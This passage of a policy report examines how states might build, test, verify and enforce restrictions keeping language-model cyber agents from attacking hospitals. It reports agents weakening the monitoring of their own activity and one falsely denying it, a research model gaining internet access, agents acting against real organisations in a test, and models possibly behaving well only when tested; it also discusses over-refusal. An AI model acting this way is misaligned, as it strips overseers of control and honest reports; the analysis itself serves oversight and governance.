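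OpenAI changed its procedures after a further lapse, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says it now trains those models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and a review before the model moves from research to use by staff or the public.

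These measures suit a company that owns the data centre. They would work poorly for the agent in the opening case, which is meant to operate inside someone else's network and may be unable to receive an order to halt. An agent that had already started deleting a hospital's records could also do a great deal of damage in the thirty-five seconds before it stopped.

Two other cases concern the safeguards. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own activity. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence in finishing a task, but had no satisfying explanation. The monitoring, meant to let people see what the agents did, failed because the agents could change it.

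Developers who put an exclusion list or a target check in the program around a model usually assume that the model cannot alter it. This is easiest to guarantee when the program runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot access. It is harder when an agent has to carry its own software into an isolated network, because the model and its restrictions may then share one machine. An agent good enough to take over an enemy's server may also be able to edit a list of hospitals stored on the machine it runs on.

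### Restraint that nobody sees

Public cases probably overstate how often limits fail, though nobody can tell by how much. A hospital that loses its records calls the police, while the staff of one that an agent recognised and left alone may never learn that anything was on their network. Public cases are also few, and they seldom come with a total from which to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI's 19 cases, for example, cannot be turned into a rate without the number of times its agents stayed within bounds. AISI's test in July did have a total, but AISI ran it with some safeguards switched off. Laboratory tests such as ScopeBench remain the better source for rates, even though their tasks are artificial.

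Stuxnet's restraint is known only because the malware escaped and spread around the world, which let researchers find the limits written in its code. Kaminska and colleagues see this kind of analysis as a way to hold states to account, since anyone with a copy can judge whether the designers tried to limit the damage. A language-model agent may leave much less evidence. Investigators might recover some of its commands, but the model could be running on a distant computer, and its inclination to refuse is not written down anywhere as a rule. They could have trouble telling whether the agent spared a hospital because of a restriction or simply had no use for it.

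By early December 2026, no public report had confirmed the wartime use of a language-model agent under restrictions based on IHL. States usually keep such operations secret, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that none has taken place. Nayak and colleagues looked for autonomous systems among the defensive AI tools that governments have disclosed. In every tool they found, an analyst still authorises each action. They excluded the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid from their comparison because the forensic evidence pointed to human operators. The nearest precedent is still NotPetya, which its operators launched during the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. It spread without human direction and disabled hospital systems, but it contained no language model and no rule about what to spare.

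## Reviews, tests and inspection: verifying a restriction

No wartime use of such agents has been confirmed, so a state would have to find out before launch whether its agent refuses protected targets. Its enemies would have to decide whether to believe the state's claims about the agent, and after an attack, investigators might need to establish what the agent had done. The state's evidence may be good enough for its own purposes but fail to persuade a rival, because the rival can't see the software or choose the tests.

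### Who must review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit, in some or all circumstances, the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Each state carries out this weapons review itself, and the article does not oblige it to publish the result.

The United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, also review weapons as a matter of policy, but don't accept a legal duty to do so. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue that every state has a related duty under the Geneva Conventions, which require states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. In their view, a state that fields a military AI system without assessing whether it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations.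 This duty would suit cyber agents better than Article 36, because it covers more than weapons and continues after a system enters service.

Under Article 36, each state decides what counts as a weapon. Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer, and Damian Copeland, a weapons law specialist, discuss this in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021). Some lawyers class cyber tools only as methods of warfare, because the harm comes from the target's own response to instructions. Tattersall and Copeland could name only three states that had publicly said their reviews cover cyber capabilities: Britain, Australia and the United States. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, Brazil said in 2021 that Article 36 must guide how states develop and acquire such capabilities.

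Many agents will run on language models that companies built for civilian customers. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that such software needs a legal review once a state acquires it for use in conflict. The buying state must do its own review even if the selling state has already done one. But the developer holds much of the information the buyer needs, and may refuse to share trade secrets.

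### Nine parts and five rounds of tests

Tattersall and Copeland divide the review of an autonomous cyber capability into nine parts. For the agent in the opening case, they would cover:

1. Design, technical features and performance, including how the agent chooses its commands and whether a human can override it.
2. Normal or expected use, here disabling the servers that schedule army deliveries. Reviewers do not have to foresee every misuse.
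3. Whether the agent is a new weapon, means or method of warfare that needs a review.
4. Specific law, meaning any rule that bans or limits this type of weapon. No such rule yet exists for autonomous cyber capabilities.
5. General law, including the rules on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons, proportionality and environmental damage.
6. Other international law, such as the law of neutrality.
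7. Public interest and social conscience, under a long-standing treaty provision known as the Martens Clause.
8. Domestic law, if necessary.
9. The conclusion, which may permit the agent only under certain conditions.

A restriction on attacking hospitals comes under the fifth part. Reviewers of a conventional missile ask whether soldiers can aim it accurately and presume the soldiers will use it lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption no longer holds when software carries out targeting decisions. Reviewers must then also test whether the software can follow the rules on precautions in attack, including special protection. The state has to turn those rules into measurable standards, such as 98 or 99 per cent certainty that a target is a military objective.

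Most cyber tools serve a single operation and seldom report back, so nearly all the data for a review must come from tests. Tattersall and Copeland propose five steps. Reviewers check how the code expresses the legal rules and what data the agent learned from, then run the agent on an isolated copy of its target. Next they test it on a cyber range, which is a simulated network with other machines, and then on a range connected to a scale model of physical equipment. The last step is a live environment, probably with the harmful part of the agent removed. This step is the most realistic, but it can also endanger outsiders. During a test in July 2026, AISI's agents acted against real organisations.

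States may not be testing these restrictions carefully. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Nayak and colleagues report that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. If any have done so in secret, outsiders cannot know whether the reviewers tested how the agent treats hospitals.

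### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run an agent 3,000 times on networks that contain hospital servers, and it never attacks one. If its true rate of violations were 0.1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 per cent. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials:

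| Trials without a violation | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

ScopeBench, which tests whether agents keep to their limits, gave each model 180 runs with limits. A model with no violations would therefore have shown only that its violation rate was below about 1.7 per cent. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, an agent that met 200 protected systems would have an 18 per cent chance of attacking at least one.

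The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers build 30 networks and run the agent 100 times on each, they have 3,000 trials but only 30 different situations. An agent that recognises a hospital once will probably recognise it again on the same network. If the outcome depended entirely on the network, the first row of the table would apply, with a limit of 9.5 per cent.

The result also applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 2 per cent of the hospitals in a real operation keep their records in a language the testers never used, and the agent fails to recognise half of those hospitals. It would then attack 1 per cent of all hospitals, ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. More trials on the same kinds of network would not reveal this. Goussac and Liivoja describe AI systems as brittle because they may perform worse when conditions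 differ from their training data. An enemy can also change the conditions deliberately.

Testers also need to include lawful targets, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test containing only protected ones. They need to report how they chose the test networks as well.

### What a reviewer can learn from the code

When a restriction is simple, inspection can support a broader conclusion than any number of trials on a trained model could. With a fixed exclusion list, a reviewer who reads the checking program can establish that it will block every command addressed to a listed hospital, including commands that no tester tried.

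Before relying on the conclusion, the reviewer must check that the agent has no other route to the network and cannot edit the list, and that the machine is running the version the reviewer read. The reviewer cannot tell from the code whether the list is complete or up to date. The program also would not stop the agent from disabling unlisted equipment that a listed hospital's server depends on.

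A reviewer cannot check a trained model's tendency to refuse by reading the model. Tattersall and Copeland want reviewers to concentrate on whether an agent's effects are predictable. They also note that the code of autonomous systems may run to millions of lines, too many for people to read. This is a good reason to keep the part that blocks commands small and separate, so that reviewers could inspect it and test the part that has to recognise hospitals.

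### When an update needs a new review

A review applies to the version that the reviewers examined. Vestner and Borgesano follow the Tallinn Manual's standard, which calls for a new review after significant changes but not after minor ones that leave operational effects unchanged. Tattersall and Copeland describe an agent whose developers replace its means of entry. If the agent still has the same effect on the same target network, the state might not consider it new. A different target or a different way of causing harm would require further review.

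This standard is harder to apply to a language model, because a small change in training can alter behaviour that the developers did not mean to change. Suppose they install a newer model to make the agent better at navigating networks. The exclusion list would still work, because it is outside the model, but the 3,000 trials were run on a model that the agent no longer uses. Unless the developers can show that the update did not affect refusals, they need to run the tests again.

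Agents that keep learning during an operation are harder still to review. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) say that systems that learn in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that weapons require. They make this point in passing, in an argument about definitions, and do not test it. Tattersall and Copeland are less categorical and expect reviews of such systems to become continuous. Developers could avoid the problem by freezing the model before launch, but even a frozen model responds to the text it accumulates during the operation, so tests also need to cover long missions.

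Reviews could also take place closer to each operation. Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany reviews cyber means alongside operational planning, when lawyers know the intended target and can consider what else is on the network. Buchan (2026) similarly argues that reviews can help commanders understand how they may lawfully use complex technologies. Reviews at this stage would suit an agent that is safe on an isolated military network but unreliable in a shared data centre.

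### Why a rival cannot simply inspect the agent

Arms control inspectors can count missiles and come back later to see whether any are missing, but a cyber agent is a set of files that its owner can copy in seconds. A state could show inspectors an agent that refuses to attack hospitals and keep another copy without that restriction, or change the inspected copy as soon as they left.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the agent, a short code calculated from its files that changes if anyone alters them. They could later use it to prove whether another copy was identical, but they would need to examine the agent during the operation to know which copy the state had launched.

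Inspecting an agent may also destroy its value. Many cyber tools work only while defenders do not know about the flaw being exploited or cannot recognise the tool's code. Tattersall and Copeland cite a security researcher who observed that malware developers tend to discard code after one use because antivirus companies learn to detect it. A rival that inspected the whole agent could protect its military networks against it within days.

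A state could instead reveal only the restriction. Inspectors could then confirm that the checking program blocks the right addresses, but not that the agent uses the program. An enemy who saw the exclusion list would also learn which addresses the agent will leave alone.

Goussac and Liivoja point out that military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so they regard national reviews as the main way for states to show that they can use their systems lawfully. A state could explain how it conducts reviews, when, and by what standards, without disclosing the results. Nayak and colleagues go further and propose that each review panel include an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in IHL, and that states deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of a system becoming ready for use. Either arrangement would give a rival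 some reason to believe that a serious review took place, but the rival would still have to trust the state to use the version it had reviewed.

### Proposals for verifying agreements about AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for agreements on the largest AI systems. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but they expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

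Their methods are for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes, and a cyber agent may need only one computer. Such a small deployment would probably fall within the sensors' margin of error and involve too few people for whistleblower programmes to be reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds a similar limit in the search for undeclared computing capacity. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 high-end chips) but may miss smaller ones.

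Other proposed methods are meant to prove which model is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI systems in use. In hardware attestation, a sealed part of a processor produces a signed statement of the software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model or its input. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that would run only work a verifier had approved in advance. For each method, the table gives the main gap for a cyber agent and the published estimates of maturity.

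| Method | Maturity | Gap for a cyber agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Two to three years away | The state can run another copy on other hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof of which model ran | Five to ten years of research; far too slow for leading models | A proof identifies the model but does not show that it spares hospitals |
| Signed records of an agent's commands | Basic form in use at two of four major providers | A state running its own model controls the signing |
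| Advance approval of work | Two to five years; medium feasibility | The verifier may need to see the algorithms |
| Evaluation reports | Ordinary reports in use; tamper-proof ones need research | The state may deploy a different version |

Of these methods, only third-party evaluation would examine how an agent treats hospitals. An outside laboratory could test the agent and record its fingerprint, and attestation could then show that the same software was running later. Neither step is secure yet. Ansari finds that no provider offering evaluation reports signs the results, so readers have to trust whoever produced them. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest party may recognise a test and make its system behave well during it.

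Fifteen of Ansari's 20 methods use technology already in commercial use. But none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own model, and 17 are rated inadequate, because almost all depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the system. The ratings are mostly one person's, though a second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings of technological maturity and agreed exactly on five. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the chip features most needed to verify treaties, such as off-switches and built-in meters, are still in research and development.

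These methods would work best if states ran their agents only from declared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving such a centre, for both sides to verify later. The design is still schematic. An attacking state is very unlikely to let its enemy's monitors record a live operation, and the device would not record the activity of an agent that had carried its own model into an isolated network.

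### Establishing afterwards what the agent did

Suppose the agent in the opening case wipes the server with the patient records, and the server turns out to belong to the hospital. Investigators can often reconstruct what happened from backups and the records of neighbouring machines. But the damage may be the same whether the agent failed to recognise the hospital, recognised it and carried on, or had no restriction because its operators had removed it. Investigators would need the agent's own log to distinguish these cases.

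A useful log would record the files the agent read, the commands it ran, the result of every target check and any human approval. It would also record refusals, which leave no damage to investigate. Tattersall and Copeland suggest building logging into autonomous tools, but a tool that never reports back may leave its only log on the enemy's machine or delete it when it leaves. If the agent sends its log back, the state that launched it decides what outsiders see.

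A digitally signed log could still contain false entries or leave some out. The state could also deposit the log's fingerprint with a neutral body straight after the operation, without revealing the contents, so that it could not rewrite the log unnoticed if the hospital later complained. The log could still have been false when the fingerprint was deposited. The agent must also be unable to alter the log, since OpenAI has already described agents that weakened their own monitoring.

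Investigators should be cautious about the reasons an agent gives. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and may write that a server "appears to be military", but Ansari cites research showing that such text does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The files the agent opened are better evidence. If the agent had read 40 patient records before deleting the server, investigators would know that it had the information it needed to stop.

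Investigators also have to establish who sent the agent. In the eleven operations they examined, Nayak and colleagues found comparatively strong technical evidence for attribution but almost no legal consequences or compensation. But they selected operations that someone had already attributed to a state, so their finding is weak evidence of how often attribution fails.

If investigators can show that a state's armed forces launched the agent, they do not have to prove that a human chose the hospital. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. It is harder to hold a state responsible for an agent that a private group launched on its behalf. The International Court of Justice requires proof of "effective control", and has held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting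 its targets, are not enough. The criminal liability of an individual commander is a separate question.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm its agent causes while acting on its own. The state would escape responsibility if it proved that it had kept the agent under sufficient human control, as measured by their score, and that the harm came from an action outside the agent's programmed limits. This exception could excuse a state whose agent ignored its restriction and attacked a hospital. But having to prove both points would give the state a reason to keep complete logs.

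## State conduct: reasons to keep or remove restrictions

A rival cannot inspect an agent in use, so a restriction will last only as long as the state that owns the agent wants to keep it. Whether the state wants to keep it depends heavily on the target. A hospital's patient records have little military value, but an army may draw its electricity from the same grid as the hospital, so a state may have more reason to remove a restriction on attacking the grid.

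### Why a state might remove a restriction

Armies share electricity, fuel, ports and telephone networks with civilians. The law often allows attacks on these dual-use objects, so an agent that refused to attack any of them would deny its commanders lawful targets. Several states have shown that they want to be able to attack such objects.

The best-known case is Ukraine's power grid, where hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours in December 2015. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. US prosecutors attributed both attacks to Russian military intelligence in the indictment that covers NotPetya, but Russia denies involvement. The security company Mandiant linked the same group to another outage in October 2022, which coincided with missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. The 2015 attack is evidence of what a state wants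 to hit, but human operators carried it out, so it isn't evidence of how an autonomous agent behaves.

Some states prepare such attacks long before any war. In February 2024, US security agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. They did not describe an outage, but they judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement, and a Chinese government agency has accused the United States of inventing the story.

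The United States has reportedly made similar preparations. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the United States had planned to disable parts of Iran's power grid if nuclear talks failed and war followed. In 2019 the newspaper reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's grid. President Trump called the report untrue. In January 2026, after US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off most of the lights in Caracas, but gave no details.

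Much of this evidence consists of accusations and press reports, and some of the activity took place outside any armed conflict. Still, three of the strongest cyber powers seem to want access to their rivals' electricity supply, so they would probably not accept a restriction on attacking whole power grids. A restriction on attacking only hospital systems would have blocked none of these operations, because none directly targeted those systems.

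A state may also fear that its enemy will exploit protected status. An army that knew its opponent's agents spared medical systems could move its logistics software onto a hospital's servers, or misuse a digital emblem. Under existing law, a hospital used for acts harmful to the enemy can lose its protection after a warning. Chatham House, a London research institute, calls the protection of medical care significant but not absolute, and warns that describing it as absolute may make the law seem less relevant and lead to more violations. A commander who could lift the restriction for one hospital that had lost its protection would have little reason to remove it for all hospitals.

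False refusals give commanders a more ordinary reason to remove restrictions. When protected systems are rare, most of an agent's refusals may be mistaken. A similar problem arose in civilian government work in 2025, when a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. A force in the middle of an operation probably could not wait for its supplier to make such adjustments.

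Human approval of doubtful targets also takes time. If commanders believe the enemy's agents do not wait for approval, they will be tempted to skip it themselves.

### Why a state might keep a restriction

A commander who orders the removal of a hospital check leaves evidence of having thought about hospitals and chosen not to spare them, which prosecutors could use to prove intent. The news site The Record reports that the International Criminal Court plans to prosecute cyber war crimes, including attacks on critical civilian infrastructure. The United States, Russia and China are not members of the court, but it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. The risk of a trial is probably small for senior officials in powerful states, but it is larger for officers who travel and for the staff of companies that supply the agents.

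Malware can also return to the state that released it. NotPetya hit the Russian oil company Rosneft as well as its targets in Ukraine. WannaCry, which spread using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, disrupted hospitals in Britain, a close US ally. Hospitals in many countries run the same commercial software, so an agent built to enter an enemy's systems could probably enter some of its own state's too. A restriction on attacking medical systems would reduce the damage if the agent strayed, but it would help less if an enemy captured and altered the agent.

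A cyber agent that spreads beyond its target country can widen a war. NATO's members have said that a serious cyber attack could trigger their mutual defence clause. If an agent spread to hospitals in a NATO country, the state that sent it might end up in conflict with the whole alliance. A restriction against attacking hospitals lowers that risk, but limits on where the agent can spread probably lower it more.

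Allies may also make their help depend on restraint. At a conference in Jordan on 7 December 2026, states adopted a declaration on behalf of the 133 countries that have joined a global initiative on IHL. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), they pledged to review and adjust their support for warring parties in light of those parties' compliance with the law, and to do so consistently in all conflicts. If they kept that pledge, a state that relied on foreign weapons or intelligence would have a concrete reason to keep its agents away from hospitals. But the declaration identifies implementation as the main challenge, and governments have often kept arming allies accused of violations.

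A state may keep a restriction because it would gain little by removing it. Deleting patient records, for example, rarely helps an army advance. If a commander never wanted to attack hospitals, the restriction hinders them only when the agent wrongly refuses a lawful target.

### When neither side can see the other's restriction

Suppose that states A and B are at war, and both have agents that spare hospitals and the power supplies hospitals depend on. By removing its restriction, a state gains military advantage worth 2 points and does harm worth 5 points to the other side. The numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives work:

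| | B keeps its restriction | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its restriction | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +2 |
| A removes it | A: +2, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If A's choice does not affect B's, A does better by removing its restriction. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B keeps its own, and −3 instead of −5 if B removes it. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both remove their restrictions and get −3 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by keeping them.

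The result would change if A and B could see each other's restrictions. If B would immediately copy whatever A did, A could expect −3 from removing its restriction and 0 from keeping it, so it would keep it. No existing inspection method lets B see A's restriction, but B can see some of the damage the agents do. If B keeps its own restriction until it concludes that A has removed its restriction, A can expect 2 − 5p points from removal, where p is the probability that B finds out. A then does better by keeping its restriction only if p is above 40 per cent.

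Mistakes weaken the arrangement further. A restricted agent will miss some protected systems, and B may take an accidental attack on a hospital as proof that A has removed the restriction. Suppose that B would notice a real removal 90 per cent of the time, but would also wrongly infer one 60 per cent of the time when A had kept the restriction. A can then expect −3 if it keeps the restriction and −2.5 if it removes it, so A does better by removing it even though B would very probably notice. In this example, A does better by keeping the restriction only if the difference between the two probabilities exceeds 40 percentage points. An agent that recognised hospitals more reliably would therefore strengthen the arrangement as well as hit fewer hospitals. A state that hit a hospital by mistake would also have a reason to admit it quickly and show its logs, so that its enemy did not conclude that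 it had removed the restriction.

A state may keep its restriction, whatever its enemy does, if it would lose more than it gained by removing it. If removal gained A 2 points but lost it arms deliveries worth 3, A would be 1 point worse off, whether or not B kept its own restriction. B could rely on A's self-interest and would not have to inspect anything.

The military gain also differs by class of target. If attacking hospitals is worth only 0.2 points to A, and B never mistakes an accident for a removal of restrictions, a 4 per cent chance of B finding out is enough to offset the gain. The gain from attacking power grids may be much larger than 2 points. Two enemies might therefore spare each other's hospitals for years without any means of verification, while preparing to cut off each other's electricity.

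The example describes what governments might do, whether or not the law permits it. A state's duty to respect hospitals does not depend on its enemy's conduct, and the Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against medical units. If B's agents attacked A's hospitals in retaliation, B would be breaking the law too. But a state may lawfully remove a restriction stricter than the law, such as a refusal to target any substation. Its enemy might still see the removal as a provocation.

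### The dispute over military usage limits

A 2026 court case showed how the US government reacted when someone else set limits on its use of an AI model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use were looser than the public ones and by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

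In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

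Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
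| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department could reasonably see a risk in a supplier that refused certain uses |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The district judge, Rita Lin, also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected. In the other case, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November 2026) argued that the full appeals court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. No decision on the rehearing had been reported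 by early December, so one designation remained in force.

The appeals court took the risk of false refusals seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Neither the appeals court nor the district court had evidence that this had happened. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges also worried at the May hearing that Claude was unpredictable, and that one called it "a fundamental black box". In the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Unpredictability is also a weak argument for removing limits, because an unpredictable model may attack the wrong target as easily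 as it may refuse a legitimate one.

The dispute is only indirect evidence about restrictions on attacking protected targets. Anthropic already permitted offensive cyber operations. The department did not ask for permission to attack a hospital unlawfully, and "all lawful uses" does not include such an attack. According to the US District Court, Hegseth's complaint was about control. He told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. A restriction that the armed forces wrote and could lift themselves would not raise that objection.

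Anthropic's victory in San Francisco did not establish a right to restrict how the government uses its models. Judge Lin found the punishment of the company unlawful but accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. Governments can therefore avoid a supplier's restriction by buying a comparable model without it, if one is available.

### What a supplier can enforce

The two prohibitions in the Claude Gov terms were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model, so it might never have learned of a violation. Claude Gov does score prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitoring cannot intervene or change what the model does.

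A supplier's restrictions bind a state only while the supplier runs the model. Anthropic ended the two criminal and espionage campaigns of 2025 by closing accounts on its own service, but a supplier cannot do that to a state that has its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The state can also remove the model's trained refusals. The restriction then becomes a promise, which the supplier can try to enforce only by going to court or withholding later versions.

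Withholding later versions may give a supplier some leverage while models improve quickly, because an armed force that loses access will soon have an outdated model. Hegseth acknowledged that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic even after acting against the company. But the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that a government may also try to compel a supplier. In the opening case, the supplier could not stop an agent that carried its own model from wiping the hospital's server, even if the contract forbade such an attack.

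### What states have promised

Other states have less direct control than a supplier, but they can make removing a restriction more politically damaging. They have made several commitments relevant to cyber operations, most of which are not legally binding.

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for the use of digital technology, and the General Assembly then called on states to follow them. Under one of these norms, states should not conduct or support digital activity "contrary to [their] obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. A state that considers an enemy power station a lawful target can accept this norm and still attack the station.

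The 2024 Red Cross resolution leaves states similar room. Before it, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, had never addressed the use of digital capabilities in armed conflict, according to the conference's background document (2024). The text in the ICRC's casebook calls on warring parties to protect civilian infrastructure that serves several states, such as undersea cables, and to respect humanitarian staff and property in their digital activities, in both cases in line with their existing legal obligations. Digital Watch's *International Red Cross adopts resolution to shield civilians from harmful cyber activities* notes that the resolution also calls for further study of how IHL applies. Zhou's (2026) *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities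 in armed conflict* explains that states are continuing that discussion in the global initiative on IHL, where one working group deals with digital activities.

Another of the initiative's groups works on protecting hospitals. According to the ICRC's *UNSCR 2286 10 years on*, Nigeria, Pakistan, Spain and Uruguay chair the group, which is tasked with identifying practical ways to carry out the existing rules. Its outcome document, which the ICRC's *A collective step forward* (2026) presented on 12 November, adds new political support for protecting hospitals. The document is not a treaty, so it does not itself oblige states to build restrictions into their agents. In May, the ICRC, the World Health Organization and Médecins Sans Frontières had asked all states to include the protection of health care in their military doctrine. A state whose doctrine required its forces to spare hospitals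 would have an obvious reason to give its agents the same rule.

The Jordan declaration of December goes further on AI, affirming that its military uses must remain under human control. On its plain wording, this includes cyber agents. However, the declaration does not require an agent to refuse anything, and a human in full control could still order an attack on a hospital. China, which the United States accuses over Volt Typhoon, helped to launch the initiative behind the declaration. The alleged conduct is not strictly inconsistent with that role, because IHL does not cover entering a foreign water company's network in peacetime. But a state's signature on such a declaration is weak evidence of how it will use that access in a war.

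The most direct attempt to regulate autonomous weapons took place in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the convention works by consensus. Citing the Guardian, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) says the talks on a stronger mandate broke down on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

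The conference instead asked states to develop an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would bind them. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that experts have two years to draw up the text. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States and Russia, which have the technology, as reluctant to accept binding rules. Either country could block such rules because the instrument requires consensus.

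Even binding rules might not cover cyber agents. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons systems, and an agent that deletes files or switches off a server is not lethal in the ordinary sense, although patients may die if the target is a hospital. Whether the rules apply will depend on how the experts define a weapon and its lethality. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes cyber capabilities, which suggests that the United States would resist a definition that covered them. If the definition excludes cyber agents, one that chose its own targets in a hospital's network would remain subject only to the general law.

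The record on physical attacks is a reason for caution about all these promises. In 2016 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned attacks on health care in Resolution 2286. Ten years later, AFP's *WHO, ICRC, MSF denounce rise in attacks on health services* (2026) reported that the three organisations said the situation was "even worse". Maon argues that states are good at writing laws and poor at enforcing them. Throughout that decade, states had clear rules on hospitals and could often see who had broken them. With cyber agents, the rules would be less clear and it would be harder to see what had happened.
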